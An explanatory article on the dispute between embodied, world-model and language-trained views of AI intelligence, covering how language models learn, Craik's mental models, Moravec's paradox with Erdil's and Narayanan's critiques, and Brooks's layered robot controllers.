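# Embodied and world-model views of intelligence, and Moravec's paradox

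## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

The embodied view of intelligence, a position in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, holds that intelligence depends on having a body whose physical contact with the world feeds back into what the system senses and does. A related position emphasizes a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop, especially after an action. Supporters of both positions often cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning tasks that are hard for people are comparatively easy for machines, while perception and movement, which are easy for people, are very hard for machines. The opposing view is that AI trained mostly on language can become generally intelligent without a body.

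By late 2026, AI was much better at abstract reasoning than at perception and movement, as Moravec's paradox describes. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code that a computer can check step by step, according to Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude also writes 90% of Anthropic's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). In April, Google said AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

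Robots are not yet reliable at housework. The computer scientist Yann LeCun said in a lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), that any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without first learning how, and that no robot comes close. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded robots task by task for the research group Epoch AI and found none that, as of February, could do all three parts of cleaning a kitchen: the dishwasher, the washing and putting away of other items, and the surfaces. Robots have improved since. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, relays a report by the company Figure that its humanoids finished 56% of trials of chores such as making beds and folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes. But in October Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in The Conversation's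 *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that there was still no robot system that reliably handles a load of laundry from basket to ironing.

People read this contrast in opposite ways, and they disagree on three questions. The first is what intelligence consists of. Whatever lets a child clear a table may be the core of it, in which case a theorem prover without it lacks something central, or table-clearing may be a separate skill whose absence matters no more than a mathematician's inability to juggle. The second is whether progress made mostly through language counts as progress towards intelligence in general, or only towards skill at language, mathematics and code. The third is what the contrast implies for timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. If AI must first acquire physical skills, and does so slowly, a forecast based on recent progress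 in mathematics and programming will be too early.

### How a language model learns

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further with feedback. Many LLMs now also take images, sound and video as input. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. LeCun gives 30 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion words, as a typical amount of training text.

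In next-token prediction, the network receives a stretch of text, say "She carried the cup to the", and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "table" 0.3, "sink" 0.2 and "moon" almost nothing. The text continues with "sink", so the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Had the network given "sink" a probability of 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and moves on to more text. Nobody gives the network a definition of a cup or a sink, and it comes to encode information about them because doing so improves its predictions.

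Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and uses a different signal. The model produces whole attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a score, called a reward. The score may come from people who compare answers, a program that tests whether code runs correctly, or a proof checker. Suppose the model writes ten versions of a program and two pass the tests. Training makes the choices in those two more probable and the choices in the other eight less so. After enough rounds, the model can find methods that no one wrote down for it to copy, so "it only imitates human text" is a poor description of the models of 2026.

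The method depends on scoring attempts quickly and with little effort. A computer can check a great many proofs or programs in an afternoon, but a robot practising with real crockery needs a kitchen, time, and someone to clean up, unless a simulation can replace them. The difficulty of getting feedback may therefore explain at least part of the gap between machines' ability to prove theorems and their ability to wash dishes, and this explanation doesn't require any particular theory of intelligence.

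### Policies and planning

A policy is a rule that maps what a system currently senses to what it does next. For a robot carrying a half-full cup of coffee from a table to the sink, the policy takes in a camera image and outputs a movement, many times a second. If the hand is left of the handle, it moves right; once the fingers surround the handle, they close; and once the hand grips the cup, the arm lifts. Engineers can train a policy on recordings of people doing the task, or by reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't have to compute what would happen if the arm moved differently. If every cup in the recordings was empty, the arm may swing the half-full cup at the same speed and spill the coffee. An LLM is also a policy, with the text so far as its input and the next token as its action.

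Planning adds a model of consequences. Write *s* for the state of the scene and *a* for an action. The model is then a function *f* that gives the next state, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*). By applying *f* repeatedly, the planner can follow a whole sequence of actions to its predicted end without moving anything. It also needs a cost, a number that is low when the outcome is good. For the coffee, the cost might be the cup's final distance from the sink plus a heavy penalty for liquid on the floor. Three candidate sequences might then come out as follows:

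| Candidate | Predicted outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Swing the cup across quickly | At the sink in one second, coffee on the floor | High |
| Slide it along the table | Stops against a plate | High |
| Lift it slowly and keep it level | At the sink in four seconds, coffee still in the cup | Low |

The planner picks the slow lift. In practice the robot carries out only the first small movement before looking and planning again, because prediction errors add up. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control.

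A trained policy acts immediately, but how well it acts depends on how well its training covered the situation. A planner can pursue a goal it was never trained for, because a new goal requires only a new cost function. However, it has to search before it moves, and any mistake in the model carries over into its plans. If *f* leaves out sloshing, for example, the planner will choose the quick swing. Many working systems combine the two, for instance by having a policy suggest the candidates that the planner compares.

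Much of LeCun's argument depends on this distinction. LeCun says that agents built on LLMs only map states to actions, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", while a system worth calling intelligent uses a world model to search for actions. This description of planning is standard, but the description of LLMs is open to challenge, because current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, often including what would follow from different options. That reasoning can be described as planning in words or as a policy with a longer output, and we would have to know what the network computes while it writes to choose between the two.

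### Craik's small-scale model

The idea of a world model predates the everyday use of digital computers. Kenneth Craik was a Cambridge psychologist who spent the Second World War studying how people cope with cockpits and military control panels. His only book, *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), introduced the concept of "mental models", according to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914*. *What are mental models?* points out that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had come close to the concept in 1896, when he suggested that a person reasons by forming a diagram of a situation and experimenting on it in the mind.

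Craik began with prediction. An engineer can find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it first, by translating the bridge into numbers or other symbols, working on the symbols until they yield a result, and translating the result back into a statement about the bridge. Craik argued that machines already did the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, added up oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the sea at a given place. The machine looked nothing like a tide, but it had the same "relation-structure", Craik's term for working in the same way as the original in the respects that matter for the purpose. Craik proposed that the brain may be a device of this kind. An organism that carries a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" in its head can try out alternatives, pick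 the best and react to a danger before it arrives.

Two features of Craik's model matter for the modern dispute. First, it includes the organism's own possible actions, so it can predict what would follow from an action as well as what will happen next, just as the function *f* does in the coffee example. Second, it need not be a picture. A model that leaves out most of the detail can still predict what someone needs to know, and LeCun's designs depend heavily on this.

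Craik does not settle the argument, though. He offered a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty. He also counted words and numbers among the symbols people use to model the world, so someone who thinks much of the world's structure is recoverable from text can cite him in support as easily as LeCun can.

Engineers now use the term "world model" for several different things. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, a survey for the innovation laboratory of the French data protection authority, notes that researchers disagree over whether the purpose of a world model is to understand the world or to predict its future. The survey covers systems that generate a video game scene as the player acts, systems that build three-dimensional scenes to move around in, and simulators that produce streets and weather for training cars and robots. It also covers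 LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of missing or future input instead of the input itself. A representation here is an abstract numerical description that a network computes from raw pixels or words. Chatellier does not count ordinary video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as world models, arguing that a finished clip cannot show what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

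LeCun defines a world model much more narrowly, as a predictor that takes an action as input and works on representations. This excludes simulators, digital twins and all generative models, including LLMs, so no experiment is needed to rule LLMs out. Researchers who study the insides of LLMs often use the term loosely, for any internal state from which they can read off the situation a text describes, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. So a claim that LLMs have or lack a world model means little until the speaker says which definition they are using.

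### Three claims that are often run together

Critics of language-trained AI often say it lacks contact with the real world. This can mean any of three things, and a person can accept one and reject another.

- **The body claim:** intelligence needs a body that acts in the world. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for this in the 1980s and 1990s from robots that responded directly to their sensors.
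- **The model claim:** intelligence needs a predictive model of the physical world, with or without a body. This is LeCun's central thesis, and the applications that LeCun has in view include jet engines with more than a thousand sensors, which no one would call bodies in Brooks's sense.
- **The data claim:** intelligence needs training data from the world, such as video and sensor readings, and text alone will not do. LeCun holds this as well, and devotes a part of the Brown lecture to why human-level AI requires real-world data.

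Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Brooks, for example, designed his robots to work without the kind of internal model that LeCun thinks indispensable. The opposing camp rejects the body claim and the data claim but often accepts a version of the model claim. Its members argue that a network cannot predict text about the world very well without forming some model of the world. They disagree with LeCun mainly about where such a model can come from and how good it has to be.

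The word "needs" also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a robot has to learn about physical contact from somewhere, which nobody disputes. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) observes that chatbots could learn from internet archives and digitized books, but no existing data records how hard to press on a mop. The company Tau Robotics collects such data by cleaning San Francisco apartments cheaply with remotely operated humanoids. That supports the data claim for mopping. On the strong reading, a system without such data will also fall short at work other than mopping, such as running a company or doing science. Testing that claim requires a different kind of evidence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against any version of it on which a model trained mostly on text cannot reason its way to something new. The proof has little bearing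 on the model claim, because a defender can reply that mathematics has exact symbols and rules, and none of the messiness that makes physical prediction hard.

A robot's failures in the kitchen are just as hard to interpret. It may drop a plate because it did not learn an adequate model of plates in training, or because its fingers have no sense of touch.

The three claims matter to forecasts partly because of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined. The term usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, but definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. Some cover only what a person could do at a computer, while others include the work of plumbers and nurses. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same machines in the same years and still give AGI dates far apart. LeCun rejects the term because, he argues, human intelligence is itself highly specialized.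 He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. By that standard, handling an unfamiliar kitchen well at the first attempt is better evidence of intelligence than a long list of mastered skills. LeCun still has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people.

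## Moravec's paradox: the observation, its explanation and the case against it

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the paradox its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

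The observation came from laboratories that had worked on both reasoning and physical tasks. In the early 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. Moravec recalled in his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players when a person typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

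Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. He judged the two about level in narrow kinds of reasoning, such as chess and theorem proving, and the computer a million times less capable in perception, movement and common-sense knowledge.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had drawn a similar lesson from a block-stacking robot that he and Seymour Papert built at MIT in the late 1960s. He describes it in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). The robot needed hundreds of small programs, including one to find the edges of blocks, one to recognize its own hand, and one to check by touch what the camera seemed to show. Even keeping the robot from taking blocks out of the tower it was building turned out to be a problem. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are more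 complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard. He suggested that this came as a surprise because "we're least aware of what our minds do best." People cannot describe how they see a block, so they assume the process is simple.

Allen Newell, another founder of the field, had described the same belief in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) and called it a myth. He wrote that between 1955 and 1965 researchers split into two camps. Those who modelled intelligence with continuous quantities worked on recognizing letters, speech and images. Those who modelled it with symbols worked on games, theorems and puzzles, and regarded recognition as intellectually trivial by comparison. Newell thought this division gave rise to the idea that the higher reasoning functions were easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals were hard. He did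 not test the idea, but critics of the paradox now explain it in a similar way.

### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec attributed the gap to the age of the skills. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has improved those abilities throughout. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In *Mind Children* he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older and mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

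Moravec's thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), contains an early form of the argument. Moravec noted that almost all the animals that show anything like intelligence are large and mobile. Most molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish, but octopuses and squid move fast and have good eyes and large brains. An octopus on film worked out how to pull the cork from a bowl to reach the lobster inside. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a worm-like creature with a few neurons, so the two lines must have become intelligent separately. Moravec inferred that moving through a varied world favours general methods over specialized ones, and that building mobile robots might be one route to intelligent machines. The argument is about how intelligence arose in animals, and it leaves open whether machines could become intelligent some other way.

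The explanation also changes what "easy" and "hard" mean. People usually call a task hard for machines when machines do it worse than people, so the label depends on how good people are at the task. Moravec (2000) illustrated this with arithmetic in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. A person doing a long sum uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the same brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would beat the early computers a millionfold. Those computers looked powerful at sums only because people are so bad at them, and looked feeble at vision, where people are very good.

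The remark about the veneer raises a difficulty, though, because if human reasoning works only with the support of sensorimotor knowledge, a machine without that knowledge should reason well only on narrow problems. Moravec accepted this. In a 1998 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said that the first generation of AI researchers had made a giant mistake in trying to reach full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of people's intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He expected robots to acquire that foundation in stages, as animals had. Language models have since acquired terabytes of knowledge from text, a route that Moravec's stages did not include.

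### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec thought perception was hard because it takes a great deal of computation, and he tried to work out how much. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives the calculation:

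1. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of the image, some ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

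Most of the uncertainty lies in the scaling from retina to brain. The paper describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres. Those dimensions give a ratio of at least 30,000, which is consistent with 100,000 but does not establish it. The paper's neuron counts, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a much lower ratio of 1,000 and a total of only 10¹². Merkle, in *Brain limits*, made a similar calculation using a wide range of neuron counts and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Moravec preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but in 2000 he called the scaling a "risky extrapolation".

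Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its special chips matched a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he took the two players' near parity as support for the estimate. But he had no independent measure of that efficiency. If his estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

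Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates and dates had changed:

| Period | Operations per second to match the brain | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10¹² | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | By about 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| *Robot* (1998) | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

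Between the last two rows, the computation required rose tenfold and the price Moravec allowed fell tenfold, so he needed a hundred times more computation per dollar. The date hardly changed because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

These dates are early for someone whose name is now associated with the difficulty of robotics. In the 1970s his estimate had seemed very pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. By 1998 Moravec was the optimist, and many long-time AI researchers found a timescale of a few centuries more believable. He replied that the field's slow progress was weak evidence, because the computers available to AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. In 2000 he put the remaining gap between personal computers and the brain at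 a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. That would take twenty years at the 1990s rate of one doubling a year, or thirty years at one every eighteen months.

Moravec expected machines to gain human abilities gradually as hardware improved. In 1998 he compared human skills to a landscape that a flood was slowly covering. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, which the water would reach within half a century. In *Rise of the Robots*, he likewise predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. His 1991 essay had given a timetable: programmed robots in 2000–2010, robots that learned by reward and punishment in 2010–2020, robots that rehearsed tasks in an internal simulation in 2020–2030, and robots that could also reason in 2030–2040. The simulation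 is a world model of the kind Craik described, and Moravec thought building a good one would take a large community of researchers.

Moravec was roughly right about the hardware. A single Nvidia H100, an AI training chip, has about as much raw processing power as recent estimates give the brain. But the robots are later than he predicted. He expected the first generation to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients by 2010, and in February 2026 Epoch AI could find no robot able to do every part of cleaning a kitchen. Having enough computing power to run a brain-sized program therefore does not by itself produce the program. Hanson raised a related doubt in 1998. He asked whether, if progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest would speed it up.

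### Erdil's reconstruction

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, kept Moravec's evolutionary idea but thought that a skill's age alone was a poor guide to how hard it is for machines to match. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil tried to specify which skills evolution has made hard to match.

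Erdil first compared the storage capacity of the brain and the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one corresponds to a parameter in an artificial network and takes one byte, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil put at 400 megabytes. Uncompressed, at two bits per base pair, it would take 750 megabytes. By either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to store the strength of every connection. Moravec had made the same point in 1998, comparing the brain's 100 billion neurons with the genome's few billion bits. Genes can specify the general layout of the brain, the way it learns and some basic instincts, but a person has to learn the rest. Erdil concluded that evolution is more like designing a network and its training method than like training the network.

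Erdil then estimated how much computation that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counted each firing as roughly one floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. By age 30, a person has lived about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so the brain's training up to that age takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

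Leading AI systems already used at least that much computation in 2024, and far more data than a person receives. Erdil argued that if their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman at everything. Since they were not, the brain must have better methods for some tasks. The claim about data clearly holds for text, since nobody reads trillions of words, but it is less obvious for vision and touch, which supply a person with information all day.

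Erdil looked for the brain's largest advantages in skills that meet two conditions. The skills must be old, because natural selection is slow, and getting better at them must have strongly affected survival or reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but Erdil argued that a good communicator among poor ones gains little, so selection for it stayed weak until human culture took off. Abstract reasoning matters a lot but is too recent. Data is a separate factor, because AI can make up for worse methods where it can train on much more material than a person could see in a lifetime.

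Erdil acknowledged that the argument also assumes evolution did not find the best possible design for vision early on. If it had, further time would have added nothing. He doubted that it had because AI still did poorly at some tasks, which suggests that good designs take a long time to find. This reasoning is a little circular, because the theory is supposed to explain the poor performance. Erdil called the evidence less than decisive.

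Erdil also explained why the paradox seems strange. People differ little in skills that have been under natural selection for a long time. Nobody's genes give them a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but Erdil thought that genetic differences could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the rest, so chess looks harder than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles, when the true order is the reverse. As a rough forecasting rule, among tasks that people have practised for equally long, those with a wide gap between the median person and the best should be automated sooner.

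Erdil listed work that, by this reasoning, should be automated early, and some jobs that should resist automation for longer. He gave no dates for either.

| Work | Erdil's reasoning | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Recent skill, large differences between researchers, but little good data | Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported |
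| Software engineering | Recent skill, abundant data | AI writes most new code at Anthropic and Google |
| Novels, music and digital art | No older than language, abundant data | Hard to score, because quality is a matter of taste |
| Parts of senior management that can be done remotely | Very recent skill, large differences between managers, but scarce data | Hard to score, because Erdil expected AI to assist managers more than replace them |
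| Car repair, plumbing and surgery (late) | Heavy demands on perception and dexterity | Robots still struggle with ordinary housework |

The first two rows and the last fit Erdil's predictions well. AI's share of the code overstates how much of the job it has taken over, but he had predicted partial or full automation. However, he was writing in December 2024, when chatbots already wrote fluent English and useful code and no robot did housework, so much of the order he predicted was already visible.

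### Narayanan's objections

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejected the paradox altogether in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026). His first complaint was that nobody had ever tested it. To do so, researchers would have to choose a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two measures against each other. Narayanan argued that researchers make that choice of tasks without noticing.

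Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Programmers solve thousands of these, and the solutions get little attention. Other tasks are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. They concentrate on the remaining tasks. When a task is easy for people and hard for AI, researchers know it can be done and want to find out how. When a task is hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, it makes a valuable product.

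A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of the four possible groups. Researchers discuss all the tasks on which people and AI differ, but only 25 from each of the other two groups:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 250 exist, 25 discussed | 250 exist, 250 discussed |
| **Hard for people** | 250 exist, 250 discussed | 250 exist, 25 discussed |

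The correlation for a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row is (*ad* − *bc*) divided by the square root of the product of the two row totals and the two column totals. It runs from −1, where the two difficulties are always opposite, to +1, where they always agree. Over all 1,000 tasks, *ad* and *bc* are equal and the correlation is 0, so knowing how hard a task is for people does not help predict how hard it is for AI. Among the discussed tasks, *ad* − *bc* is 25 × 25 − 250 × 250 = −61,875. Every row and column adds up to 275, so the divisor is 275², or 75,625, and the correlation is about −0.82. Of the 275 discussed tasks that are easy for people, 250 (91%) are hard for AI, compared with half of the tasks that are easy for people in the full set.

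The example shows that selection could produce the whole pattern, but nobody has counted the real tasks in each group, and it isn't clear what should count as one task. The example does refute the popular version, in which whatever is hard for people will be easy for AI and vice versa. Moravec made the narrower claim that the tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines mostly involve perception and movement. Ignoring tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting the stock market, can't explain that, because it doesn't change which tasks are easy for people and hard for machines.

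Narayanan also objected that reasoning isn't easy for AI. The programs Moravec admired, such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks, succeeded only in closed domains where programmers could specify all the rules. Reasoning about law or medicine requires common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI. Narayanan doubted that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. Moravec would have agreed with much of this. In 1991 he complained that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, and he grouped common-sense knowledge with perception as something computers did a million times worse than people.

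The objection is weaker against the systems of late 2026 than against STRIPS. Narayanan wrote in January that AI able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported came ten months later. Narayanan's own explanation partly covers this case, because he suggested that AI improves where its answers can be checked quickly and accurately, as in chess, and a computer can check a formal proof. But a chess program chooses among a few dozen legal moves, whereas a mathematician has to decide which ideas to develop and which intermediate results are worth proving. A problem with fixed rules for checking answers can evidently require more than the narrow kind of reasoning Narayanan had in mind.

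Narayanan's last piece of evidence was computer vision, which people cited as a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, in the 1980s, but it needed graphics processors to work well. Anyone who had relied on the paradox to forecast slow progress in vision would have been wrong, and he warned that people who take comfort from slow progress in robotics could be making the same mistake.

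The episode also supports Moravec's long-held view that progress in computer vision depended on faster computers. But he was wrong about the method. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the fads that produce a simple demonstration and then stall on real problems.

### Evolution or feedback

Erdil's version of the paradox is more useful than the slogan because it makes testable predictions. As he predicted, AI has made early progress in mathematics and coding but not in plumbing. But an explanation based on data and easily obtained feedback, with no role for evolution, predicts the same order. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases where their predictions differ.

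Image recognition does not fit the evolutionary explanation. It is an ancient ability that natural selection has worked on heavily, so machines should have acquired it after language. But by Erdil's own account, programs matched people at identifying the objects in a photograph in the 2010s, years before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. His rule about data can account for this, since the internet supplied vast numbers of photographs, but then the explanation is data rather than evolution.

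Driving is also a problem for Erdil's view. It makes constant demands on perception, and most adults learn to do it tolerably well, so the small differences between people should mean it is hard to automate. Yet Narayanan describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers. Waymo needed more than 15 years of testing on public roads to reach that point, and driving doesn't require a machine to handle objects with fingers. Driving is therefore stronger evidence against a strict ranking by evolutionary age than against the idea that perception is difficult.

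Humanoid robots pose a similar problem for the evolutionary explanation, because they can sprint and box but still struggle with laundry. Animals walked and ran long before any had hands like ours, so if a skill's evolutionary age were the main source of its difficulty, walking and running should have been harder to engineer than handling objects.

Management and legal work could provide a better test. Both are recent skills with large differences between people, so Erdil's reasoning implies that AI will master their abstract parts early, although he warned that a shortage of data would hold management back. Both also lack a quick and accurate way to tell a good decision from a bad one, so Narayanan expects them to stay difficult. Evolutionary history will look like the better guide if AI runs companies and argues cases well while robots still cannot fix a sink, whereas feedback will look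 like the better guide if robots master plumbing first, after someone finds a cheap way to collect data on it.

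## Rodney Brooks: intelligence built up from acting in the world

Moravec argued that perception and movement are hard to reproduce in machines because these abilities are so old. Brooks also concluded from this history that researchers should build them first, because reasoning depends on them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) pointed out that the first vertebrates arrived about 550 million years ago, almost three billion years after single-celled life, while people have farmed for about 19,000 years and written for less than 5,000. He inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By "essence" he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

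Brooks acknowledged that the same dates could also suggest that symbols were the key invention, since human abilities grew quickly once people had them. On that view, AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the slower stages before them. He rejected this because mobile robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his own. His case therefore depends more on how well the robots worked than on the evolutionary record.

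### Robots that modelled first and moved later

In the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a mobile robot needed separate systems for sensing, planning and carrying out the plan, according to Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called this the sense-model-plan-act framework. Its best-known product was Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s. Shakey worked in four stages:

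1. A camera on the robot took a picture of the room, and a separate computer processed it.
2. The computer added what it found to a model of the room, written as statements in formal logic.
3. STRIPS, the planning program that Narayanan cited, worked on the model to find a series of actions that would reach the goal.
4. Other programs turned each action into movements and corrected them with readings from the wheels and a bump sensor.

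Shakey and its successors ran extremely slowly, even on the most powerful computers their builders could get, and most of the computing time went into perception and the model. They were also brittle, because a plan could fail if the model was wrong. Shakey's rooms contained only large blocks and wedges with a different colour on each face, and the researchers had installed dark baseboards and carefully arranged the lighting so that the camera could find where the walls met the floor. The Stanford Cart, the robot in Moravec's thesis, lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun.

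Brooks drew a more direct comparison from a self-driving vehicle project that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded in the early 1980s. The vehicle was to follow a paved road in daylight. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road and plan a path along it, but the models were often absurd. Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon then dropped the model and used programs that picked out the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it. Their vehicles drove successfully. Road-following suits this method unusually well, though, because the current image contains nearly everything needed for steering.

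### Avoid, wander, explore

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, instead divided the controller into layers that each produce a complete behaviour, with their own route from sensors to motors. The engineer builds and debugs the simplest layer, never changes it again, and adds the next layer on top. Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture because higher layers subsume, or take over, the roles of lower ones.

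A layer consists of small modules that send each other short messages and share no memory. Each module is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers and a ring of twelve sonar sensors.

The bottom layer avoids obstacles. One module converts sonar readings into the positions of nearby objects, and another stops the robot if something is directly ahead. A third treats each object as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds these forces together. If the total force is large enough, a fourth module moves the robot in the direction of the push.

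The second layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, one module picks a random heading. Another, called Avoid, adds this heading to the total force from the bottom layer and sends the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's own command.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a box stands 1 metre ahead of the robot and a wall 2 metres to its left. The box pushes the robot backwards with a force of 1/1² = 1, and the wall pushes it to the right with a force of 1/2² = 0.25. If the random heading is straight ahead with a strength of 2, the total is 1 forward and 0.25 to the right, so the robot heads about 14 degrees to the right. When the box is 0.8 metres ahead, it pushes back with a force of about 1.56. The total is then 0.44 forward and 0.25 to the right, so the robot heads about 30 degrees to the right. It begins to steer round the box, although no module has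 planned a path or identified the object as a box.

The third layer makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module blocks the wandering and starts searching for a long stretch of free space. The layer then sends the Avoid module a heading towards that space, replacing the random ones. Obstacles may still deflect the robot, so another module tracks how far it has actually moved, and the layer corrects the heading.

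A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. It can *suppress* a module's input, replacing the usual message with its own, as Avoid does with the bottom layer's command to the motors. Or it can *inhibit* a module's output, blocking the message without replacing it. Both effects wear off quickly unless the higher layer keeps sending signals. In most of the later robots, they lasted less than a tenth of a second. If the exploring layer fails or takes too long, the robot goes back to wandering and still avoids obstacles.

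No module has a complete model of the room. The bottom layer has the positions of nearby objects and the exploring layer has the distance travelled, but nothing combines them. The robot can therefore move without first building a full model or settling every disagreement between its sensors.

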